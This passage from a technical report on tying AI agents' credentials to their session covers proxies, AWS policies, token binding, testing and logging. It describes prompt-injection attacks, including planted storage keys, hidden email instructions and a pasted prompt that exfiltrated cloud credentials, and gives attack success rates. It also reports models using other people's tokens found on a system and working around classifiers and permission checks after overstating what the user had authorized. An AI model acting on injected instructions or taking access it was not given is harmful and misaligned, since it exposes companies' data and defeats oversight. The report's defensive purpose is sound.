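That is correct for an ordinary request, since nothing in it identifies Alder. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It describes a setting that lets an Enterprise customer choose which network addresses can reach Claude through its organisation. Alder could use this to stop a thief at another address from using Alder's key. But Birch's settings govern a request made with Birch's key, and Birch's owner has good reason to leave them open.

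The reason is weaker as a general claim about servers. Anthropic's servers refuse planted keys when a company proxy specifies which organisations to accept. AWS gets the same information from the route, since a request that arrives through Alder's endpoint must have come from Alder's network. Microsoft can apparently tell from the token whether it was issued under the company's policy. In each design the server checks the credential, but it relies on something the customer's side supplies and the agent cannot change.

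Tenant restrictions would not have saved Anthropic much work on Cowork. Anthropic would still have needed something to intercept the traffic, remove any false header and add the true one, which is most of what the new proxy does. The proxy can also compare the request with one exact token, which is a stricter check than comparing it with a list of organisations. Anthropic also offers tenant restrictions only to Enterprise and Console customers, and they need a suitable proxy, which someone using Cowork at home does not have.

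So the choice was a good one for this product, even though the explanation understates what the server can do. A company that already runs an inspecting proxy could use the header as well. This would add a check outside the virtual machine that would remain in place even if the agent gained control of the machine.

### Pinning a session or an organisation

The three designs put the check in different places and tie the agent to different things:

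| | Anthropic's session proxy | AWS endpoint policy | Tenant-restriction headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison happens | Inside the virtual machine | At AWS's network endpoint | Usually on the service's servers |
| Who supplies the expected value | The system that starts the session | The customer's administrator | The customer's administrator |
| Does the customer's side have to decrypt traffic? | Yes, inside the virtual machine | No, because AWS handles the request anyway | Yes, when a company proxy adds the header |
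| What it pins | One session | An organisation, a branch of it or an account | Usually one or more organisations |
| What it covers | Anthropic's API | AWS services that support endpoint policies | Services that recognise the header |
| What the agent's shell must be unable to do | Take control of the proxy | Reach AWS by another route | Reach the service by another route |

Pinning an organisation keeps Alder's contracts out of Birch's account, as long as Birch is not on the list, but it does not separate Alder's own sessions from one another. If an agent in the sales department finds a key that belongs to the legal department, an organisation-wide rule accepts it because both departments' keys belong to Alder. AWS customers can narrow this by giving each department its own account and naming that account in the policy for the department's network.

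The weakness is more serious for a company that runs agents for many customers. Suppose the search company runs sessions for both Alder and Birch behind one proxy, whose header permits both tenants because both are paying customers. The proxy would then accept Birch's key in Alder's session. The same could happen at a firm that adds a new partner to its list for every project, since each addition lets every session behind the proxy use that partner's account.

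The search company would have to set the list separately for each session, or at least for each tenant. Some proxies can already do part of this. Under Google Cloud's instructions, a proxy can limit the header to particular users or devices if it can tell which one sent the request. For agents, each tenant's sessions would need an identity that the proxy can recognise and that a program in another tenant's shell cannot use. A proxy with this information has most of what it needs for a session check. For services that offer no tenant header, checking the session's own credential is the only one of the three designs that could still work.

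## Checking that the bindings work

Testers have to send requests that should fail, because ordinary use doesn't show whether a binding works. An agent that sends the right credential gets its file whether or not the service would have refused a wrong one.

To check the bindings, Alder needs two users, two OAuth clients and a second tenant of its own at the storage service, called Cedar here. Cedar must be outside the organisation that Alder's rules permit, because an organisation-wide rule would correctly accept a key from any tenant inside that organisation.

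### Requests that should fail

Each check below changes one detail of a request that normally succeeds:

| What the tester sends | Expected result | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A token for the messaging service, to an MCP file server | 401 error | Model Context Protocol requires it |
| A role request with another customer's external ID, then one with no ID | AWS issues no credentials | The condition in the customer's trust policy |
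| A DPoP-bound token with no proof | No access, normally with a 401 error | Fett and colleagues require it |
| A DPoP-bound token with a proof from a different key | 401 error, normally marked `invalid_token` | Fett and colleagues require the refusal |
| The same DPoP proof twice | The service refuses the second request | Fett and colleagues make it optional |
| A certificate-bound token over a connection that uses another certificate | 401 error marked `invalid_token` | Campbell and colleagues require it |
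| One user's upload number with another user's token | Refusal, with no set error code | Model Context Protocol recommends it |
| Cedar's key, from inside Alder's session | The session proxy, AWS endpoint or tenant-restricted service refuses it | Alder's own configuration, or its agent vendor's |

The search company has to run the external ID check, because Alder's trust policy admits only that company's AWS account.

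A server can also refuse a token for the wrong reason. MCP prescribes the same 401 error for a token with the wrong audience and a token that has expired. If the tester used an expired token, a server that never checks the audience would still seem to pass. The tester should first confirm that the token works at the messaging service, then send it to the file server before it expires.

DPoP's error codes are more specific. A service can return `invalid_dpop_proof` if the proof is faulty, and `use_dpop_nonce` if it requires a current nonce. A tester who repeats a proof and gets `use_dpop_nonce` still doesn't know whether the service detects repeats, and has to start again with a proof that contains the current nonce.

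One repeat may not be enough when several servers share an address. If four servers keep separate lists of used proofs and each request goes to one of them at random, a repeated proof has a one-in-four chance of reaching the server that accepted the original. That server will refuse it, so the tester won't see the fault. With five repeats, the chance that all of them reach that server is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

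The check with Cedar's key has four steps:

1. From an ordinary computer outside Alder's network, the tester saves a harmless file with Cedar's key. This should succeed, which shows that the key is valid.
2. From inside Alder's session, the tester saves a file with the session's own token. This should also succeed.
3. From the same place, the tester tries to save another file with Cedar's key. This should fail.
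4. The tester confirms that the file from step 3 is not in Cedar's account.

In step 3, the tester should send the request directly from the session's shell, because the model might decline if asked to send it, and the control would then go untested. A similar request with a token from another of Alder's sessions shows whether the control binds credentials to the session or only to the organisation. Anthropic's session proxy should refuse both that token and Cedar's credential, while an organisation-wide rule should refuse only Cedar's.

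Testers also have to send the wrong-audience request, because inspecting the token may not be enough. The IETF draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025) says that OAuth gives clients no practical, standard way to confirm that a token is valid for the intended service. Under the draft, the authorization server would name that service when it returns the token. Even then, only a refused request would show that the service receiving the wrong-audience token checks the audience.

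### Public test tools

The OpenID Foundation runs a public conformance suite for FAPI 2.0. According to the foundation's *Conformance Testing for FAPI 2 and FAPI1 Advanced-Final OPs*, anyone with a Google or GitLab account can use it. The tester registers two clients with different keys and certificates at the authorization server, and the suite tries combinations that should fail, such as sending one client's valid token with the other client's certificate.

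The tester does some of the work by hand, and may have to log in several times, reject a login on purpose, or upload a screenshot of an expected error.

On July 9, 2025, the OpenID Foundation announced tests of authorization servers and clients for the final FAPI 2.0 rules (*FAPI 2.0 Security Profile and FAPI 2.0 Message Signing*, 2025). It has also added DPoP tests, including tests of nonces.

Passing the suite would give Alder weaker evidence about an MCP server than about an authorization server. The suite tests token binding by sending a GET request to a simple address that returns data, whereas MCP tool calls use POST. A pass there shows little about the MCP server unless the address and the server use the same checking code. The suite's two clients also aren't two tenants, so the certificate test shows that a stolen token fails but not that Alder's session would refuse Cedar's key.

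The testing instructions also list HTTP Message Signatures as unsupported. A company that uses these signatures to protect a tool call's arguments, which DPoP leaves unsigned, therefore needs its own test.

The suite itself has had faults. A bug report, *some mtls aliased endpoints use is not enforced in fapi2 client tests*, describes a client that passed without using the required mutual TLS address to get its token. Skokan (2024) proposed a correction on January 10, 2024, in *fix FAPI2 Client Test MTLS requirement at token endpoint*, and the linked issue is now closed. *Suggestions for DPoP related OP tests* proposes further tests, such as one that starts a login with one key and redeems the code with another. A company that depends on that check should confirm that the suite includes it.

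In the FAPI 2.0 profile, Fett and colleagues advise companies to use certified software. The OpenID Foundation's *Certified FAPI 2.0 OP Security Profile Final & Message Signing Final* has separate columns for products tested with mutual TLS and with DPoP, so a buyer can check whether a product was tested with the method it plans to use. Many entries give a version or a date, such as April 2026, and later releases may behave differently.

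Developers can also run the tests without seeking certification. *OFCS conformance status* reports such results for the go-oidc-provider software library and warns readers not to treat them as a certificate.

AWS recommends IAM Access Analyzer for refining the permissions in access policies. AWS also links to the data perimeter helper, which uses a company's activity logs to predict what a new rule would affect. This can prevent an outage by showing that the rule would block a legitimate partner. But a policy can look right and still not apply to the agent's traffic, so Alder also needs the live test with Cedar's key.

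### What each party's logs show

If a planted key gets through, the upload appears in Birch's account, where Birch's owner can see it but Alder can't. The storage company can see it too, but it looks like a customer saving a file. Alder's network equipment may record a connection to the storage service, but Alder would expect that from an agent that uses the service every day.

AWS documents this gap for its key-management service. A customer's CloudTrail logs omit operations by identities in other accounts and operations on keys in other accounts. If a storage service logs operations the same way, an upload with Birch's key to Birch's storage would be missing from Alder's log for both reasons.

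AWS (2025) narrowed the gap in February 2025, when it made network activity events generally available. These events give the owner of a VPC endpoint a record of the requests that pass through it. AWS's *Logging network activity events* lists detecting outside credentials as an example use. Alder could therefore see that somebody had used Birch's key on Alder's network, even though Birch owned both the key and the storage.

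Customers can log every call or only those that the endpoint policy refused, which carry the error code `VpceAccessDenied`. Logging only refusals costs less, but if the policy is missing or too broad, the endpoint accepts Birch's key and no refusal appears. Logging every call would still record the upload.

Logging costs extra and is off until the customer turns it on for each service. Wiz's *How to use the new CloudTrail network activity events* recommends that anyone with VPC endpoints log at least the refusals, which should be rare on a well-managed network. The refusals may also reveal legitimate traffic that a policy has blocked by mistake. Wiz sells cloud security products, but this advice concerns a feature of AWS.

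Since July 20, 2026, customers have also been able to filter these events by the identity that made the call, according to Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "UserIdentity Filtering" Feature in CloudTrail Network Activity Events*. Alder could reduce the cost by filtering out events from its busiest trusted programs, but a filter that kept only Alder's known identities would discard the record of Birch's key.

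An empty log can mean that nothing happened or that nobody turned on logging. The test with Cedar's key can show which is true, because the refusal in step 3 should appear in Alder's log. If it doesn't, Alder would probably miss a real attempt too.

Anthropic is more pessimistic about logs. It writes that after a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call", and there is no later signal to find. This point is about tool results in general, and it holds best when the agent uses its own credential, because the call then looks like the agent's normal work. Alder can distinguish a call made with a planted key, but only if Alder can read a log that identifies the credential's owner.

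Isolation can make such records harder to get. Anthropic reports that the virtual machine around Cowork keeps out endpoint detection software, which companies use to watch for attacks on employees' computers. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that needs immediate alerts has to get them from a component outside the virtual machine, such as its own network proxy.

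### When a check passes but the protection is off

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the protocol's authorization rules aren't meant for local servers that exchange messages directly with the client. A server can therefore comply with MCP without checking any tokens, and a test that sends only valid tokens would not reveal this.

Mutual TLS can fail in a similar way. A message on the IETF's OAuth mailing list mentions Undertow, a Java web server with one setting that requests a client certificate and another that requires it. If an administrator chooses the first by mistake, a client can connect without a certificate. The file service should then refuse a certificate-bound token, but faulty software might compare certificates only when it receives one. That software would pass the mismatch check in the table and still accept a stolen token from a thief who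 presented no certificate, so testers should also try a certificate-bound token without a certificate.

#### Fallback to unbound tokens

An authorization server that supports DPoP may still issue an ordinary bearer token. Requests still succeed, because the file service ignores the proofs that the client sends. The tester has to check that the token's type is "DPoP" and that the service refuses the token without a proof.

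Client registration settings can prevent some of these fallbacks, but the two standards differ in how much they guarantee:

| | DPoP | Certificate-bound tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | `dpop_bound_access_tokens` | `tls_client_certificate_bound_access_tokens` |
| Value if nobody sets it | False | False |
| What happens when it is true and the client asks for a token without a proof or certificate | The authorization server must refuse | The authorization server may refuse or issue an unbound token |

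So with certificates, Alder could turn on the setting and still receive a token that works for anyone who has it. Campbell and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to bind the token. The FAPI 2.0 profile requires authorization servers to issue only sender-constrained tokens.

Testers should use the same client registration and settings as the working agent. Otherwise, a test could pass even though binding is turned off for the agent's client or the agent's developer has used Google's opt-out setting.

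A company that adds DPoP to its services one at a time should repeat the check at each service, because one without DPoP will probably accept the bound token anyway.

#### Services that the policy does not cover

A rule that passes a test at one AWS service may still fail at another, because services don't all support the same conditions. AWS advises customers to use three of its network conditions, `aws:VpceOrgID`, `aws:VpceOrgPaths` and `aws:VpceAccount`, only if every service they want to restrict supports them. Otherwise, the conditions can produce "unintended authorization results". For a wider range of services, AWS suggests two older conditions, which name a particular network or endpoint.

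Resource control policies cover only some services. For the others, customers must attach a policy to each resource, and a new resource without one would be unprotected even if every earlier test passed.

AWS's documentation has a separate list of the services that logging covers, about 60 in all. The list includes S3, Amazon's main storage service, but not S3's Multi-Region Access Points, which give storage in several regions a single address. So Alder should run the check with Cedar's key at every service and type of address that its agents can reach, and look for each refusal in the log.

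The results can also go out of date. In *Catching Data Perimeter Drift Before It Reaches Production*, Gururajan (2026) describes how new team members can break a working perimeter because they don't know why their predecessors set it up that way. In one example, a developer tidying the code removes special address settings for AWS's management website, and private access to the site stops working. Gururajan built a tool that uses an AI coding agent to check such changes before colleagues review them, but says it does not replace monitoring or integration tests. Alder would need to repeat its checks after each change to the network, the policies or the agent's login settings.

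## What risk remains when an agent can read an attacker's credentials

Suppose Alder and its storage company have put every earlier measure in place. The storage service checks tenants, a broker keeps secrets out of the shell, and a session proxy refuses any credential except the session's own. The test with Cedar's key gave the right result. Alder's agent then opens a contract that contains Birch's key and an instruction to use it.

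Anthropic divides the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Binding credentials to sessions limits the damage but does not affect whether the model follows an attacker's instructions.

### What the agent could still do

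Alder's session proxy may not cover every shared service on the approved list. If a service it doesn't cover also ignores tenant headers, a planted key for that service would work as it did in the Claude file-upload case. Alder can mark each service on the list that has neither protection. For each one, it then has to add a check, remove the service or accept the risk.

The agent can also do harm in the right tenant with the right credential. An injected instruction might lead it to delete Alder's contracts or change a price in one, and every comparison would pass because the request comes from Alder's session. Only narrower permissions reduce this risk. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Alder's agent needs to read the contracts and save one summary, so it could have read-only access to the contracts and write access to a separate folder.

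Data can also leave through the sharing functions of the user's own account. In Anthropic's usual example of prompt injection, an email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The agent uses the mailbox it is supposed to use, so the attacker doesn't need to plant a credential. Tenant headers don't help, because the request stays in Alder's tenant until the service itself sends the data out. Alder would need a rule limiting the action, such as a ban on agents sharing anything outside the company, or a review before the action takes effect, as GitHub has for changes its agents propose.

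The last problem is faults in custom security software, such as the proxy that let the Cowork upload through. Anthropic considers standard isolation tools more dependable because skilled attackers have tested them for years. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let it act on material from a project folder before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Those flaws did not involve tenants, but a credential broker or session proxy is also custom code that handles material an attacker may have written.

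### How often models follow injected instructions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, produced many of the published figures. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. The success rate was 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses.

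Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives results from a different Gray Swan benchmark, which covers only indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan drew the attacks from public competitions in which people tried to inject instructions into leading models. It removed duplicates and selected 1,804 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer screen. A successful attack makes the agent do something harmful, such as leak private data, destroy files or make a payment.

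| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, which favors its own models, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models ran without their special protections against injection. Gray Swan tested the other models through their public interfaces, so they may or may not have had such protections.

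OpenAI's figures come from its own tests, so they are not comparable with Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an update that OpenAI published on August 3. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, posed as a user and tried to override the rules of GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool results succeeded far more often, averaging 3.77% against Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% against two sister models, Terra and Luna. A planted credential arrives in that kind of material, so the higher rates are the relevant ones for Alder.

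All of these models now have successors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The older rates are a guide to the size of the problem, but they may not hold for whatever model Alder's agent runs today.

The choice of attacks can change a result as much as the choice of model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, at the model's launch, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the benchmark results.

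#### Agents that write code

The coding results matter most for an agent with a shell, and they are much worse. Gray Swan tested with Shade, an automated attacker it had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. A newer, stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the rate to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

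Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker usually can't do. Repeated attempts in real life would also increase the chance of detection.

Every successful attack also went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possible hacking. This happened to about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Alder's agent would run on whichever model the product selects, so the combined attack success rate for both models is the better guide to its risk.

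The setting in which an agent is most vulnerable can change within months. VentureBeat reports that in February, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in one coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attack. In Anthropic's September test of computer use, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1.

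The best result was for browsing, where Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in Cowork with all its safeguards on and no attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts, ten in each of 110 scenarios. This result does not prove that the true success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 0.27% would still produce no successes in 1,100 attempts about one time in 20.

### How a small rate adds up

An agent that reads documents all day gives attackers many chances. If each injected instruction has the same probability *p* of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is:

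```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Here *n* counts only the documents that contain an attack. If Alder's agents read 10,000 documents a year and one in 100 contains an injected instruction, *n* is 100. The table applies the formula to three of the measured rates:

| Rate per attack | 1 attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
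| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks) | 3.8% | 31.9% | 97.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 12.80% (Fable 5.1, coding, stronger Shade, probes on) | 12.8% | 74.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The published figures suggest that attacks are not quite independent, meaning that the result of one gives some information about the next. The formula assumes independence. With a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, it predicts that 5.8% of attackers would succeed against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, and Gray Swan measured 4.8%. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, it predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

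A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who fails in a hard one usually keeps failing. The formula then overstates the risk from repeated attempts, but it could understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure.

If each of *n* attacks succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of successes is *n* × *p*, whether or not the attacks are independent. So 1,000 attacks at 0.1% produce one success on average. But the successes may cluster. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the agents reading those inboxes all use the same model, nearly all of them may resist the email, or many may follow it at once.

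The session proxy applies a fixed check, so it refuses Birch's key on the thousandth attempt just as it does on the first. If Alder's agent follows an injected instruction even once a year, the outcome depends on whether a check covers the attacker's route.

### When the request comes from the user

In the injection tests, hostile text reaches the agent through something it reads. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tried a different approach in a controlled exercise, emailing an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was ordinary setup work, but it included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address.

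Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so they are strong evidence about that prompt but much weaker evidence about others. The failure has a more general cause. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences look for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. It adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

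So Alder cannot treat a low injection rate as protection against a deceived employee. The controls that would have worked in the exercise do not depend on who wrote the instruction. They include a network rule that blocks the outside address and a file restriction that stops the agent from reading the credentials.

When the researchers discussed the working prompt on Slack after the exercise, someone noticed that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would know if an agent picked up the prompt.

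#### Asking the user to approve each action

Claude Code originally asked permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic says that people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows, and that it saw this happen within weeks of launch.

Users rarely refused a request, and that habit is a poor defence against one dangerous request among hundreds. The 93% approval rate alone does not show that they were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. To measure how well users catch harmful requests, a researcher would have to mix some in and count how many they approve.

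The problem will probably get worse. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread, and warns that people will approve them by reflex. Even an attentive employee would struggle to spot a planted key, because the request would name the storage service the agent uses every day, and few people could tell from a key which tenant it belongs to.

Anthropic's main response was to ask users for approval less often. A sandbox that limits where Claude Code can write and blocks the network by default cut these requests by 84%. Anthropic also built auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. It stops about 83% of the actions Claude takes beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because it misses some overreaching actions, Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a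 substitute for it.

Experienced users let Claude Code proceed without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. This supervision can work for someone who understands the commands and is watching, but an upload takes seconds, and interrupting the agent afterwards does not undo it.

### Credentials that the agent merely finds

An agent may use the wrong credential even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model lacked a login it needed and, without asking its user, used another person's access token it had found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of that model also searched for credentials.

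Training can encourage such behaviour by accident. While Anthropic was training the model behind Fable 5.1, some practice tasks rewarded it for guessing credentials. Anthropic then found related behaviour in tasks outside that training. It checked every task in that part of the training and removed the faulty ones from future runs, but Fable 5.1 had already been trained on them.

When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it also found cases in which the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorized. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

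A model that perfectly ignored hostile instructions might still try a key it came across if the key seemed useful. Injection tests don't measure this risk, because it involves no injected instructions. Alder's session proxy would refuse that key too, but an organisation-wide rule would often accept it, because most of the credentials found on Alder's systems belong to Alder's own employees.

### Whose identity an agent should have

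Anthropic asks whether an agent should be a principal, the security term for anyone or anything with its own identity and rights, or act as an extension of its user, with the user's permissions. The industry has not settled on either approach. The choice determines which rights an agent can misuse after a successful injection and whose name appears in the log.

The first reason to give an agent its own identity is accountability. South notes that services often can't distinguish an agent from the person it works for. If Alder's agent deleted a contract, the log would attribute the deletion to the employee. With a separate identity, Alder could see that the agent did it and revoke the agent's access without locking the employee out. Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, according to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka,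 Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

Otsuka and colleagues also describe the limits of a separate identity. A credential can verify which agent sent a request, but it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do next, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. An injected instruction changes the agent's behaviour without changing its credential. Agents also have no legal standing, so a person or company is still responsible for what they do.

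In a service with many tenants, an agent that has standing rights of its own and takes requests from both Alder and Birch could also become a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

Treating the agent as an extension of the user avoids this, because the agent can do only what the employee can do. It is also the easiest option to set up. But an employee's rights usually go well beyond one task. Alder's employee can delete contracts and share folders outside the company, and an agent writing a summary needs neither right.

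South favours delegation, in which the agent acts on the user's behalf but remains identifiable as separate from the user. A token can record this with an `act` claim, short for "actor". Alder's file token would keep its other claims and include these:

```json
"sub": "user-2081",
"act": { "sub": "contract-agent" }
```

The first line names the employee whose authority the request uses, and the second names the agent using it. The storage service could then let the employee share a folder outside Alder but refuse the same request from the agent. That would deal with the sharing problem, which comparing credentials cannot detect.

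Surapani and colleagues similarly model authority as passing from the human user to the tool through the company that runs the agent, the main agent and any sub-agents. Each should pass on no more authority than it received. They treat the agent as something between a fully autonomous actor and a passive extension of the user. Anthropic also thinks a blend of the two may be right, and Cowork's limited session token is an example.

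Delegation is the strongest of the three arrangements for an agent that works for one user in one tenant. It caps the agent's rights at the employee's and lets Alder set a lower limit. None of the three would stop the agent from using the planted key, so Alder still needs the session proxy.

Delegation is harder when it involves several people or agents. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover of authority well but cannot track it through a chain of agents. South adds that an agent in a team's chat channel may serve several people with different permissions, which no widely used protocol supports. Agents that alternate between working for a person and working alone would need a delegated token when acting for someone and their own identity otherwise.
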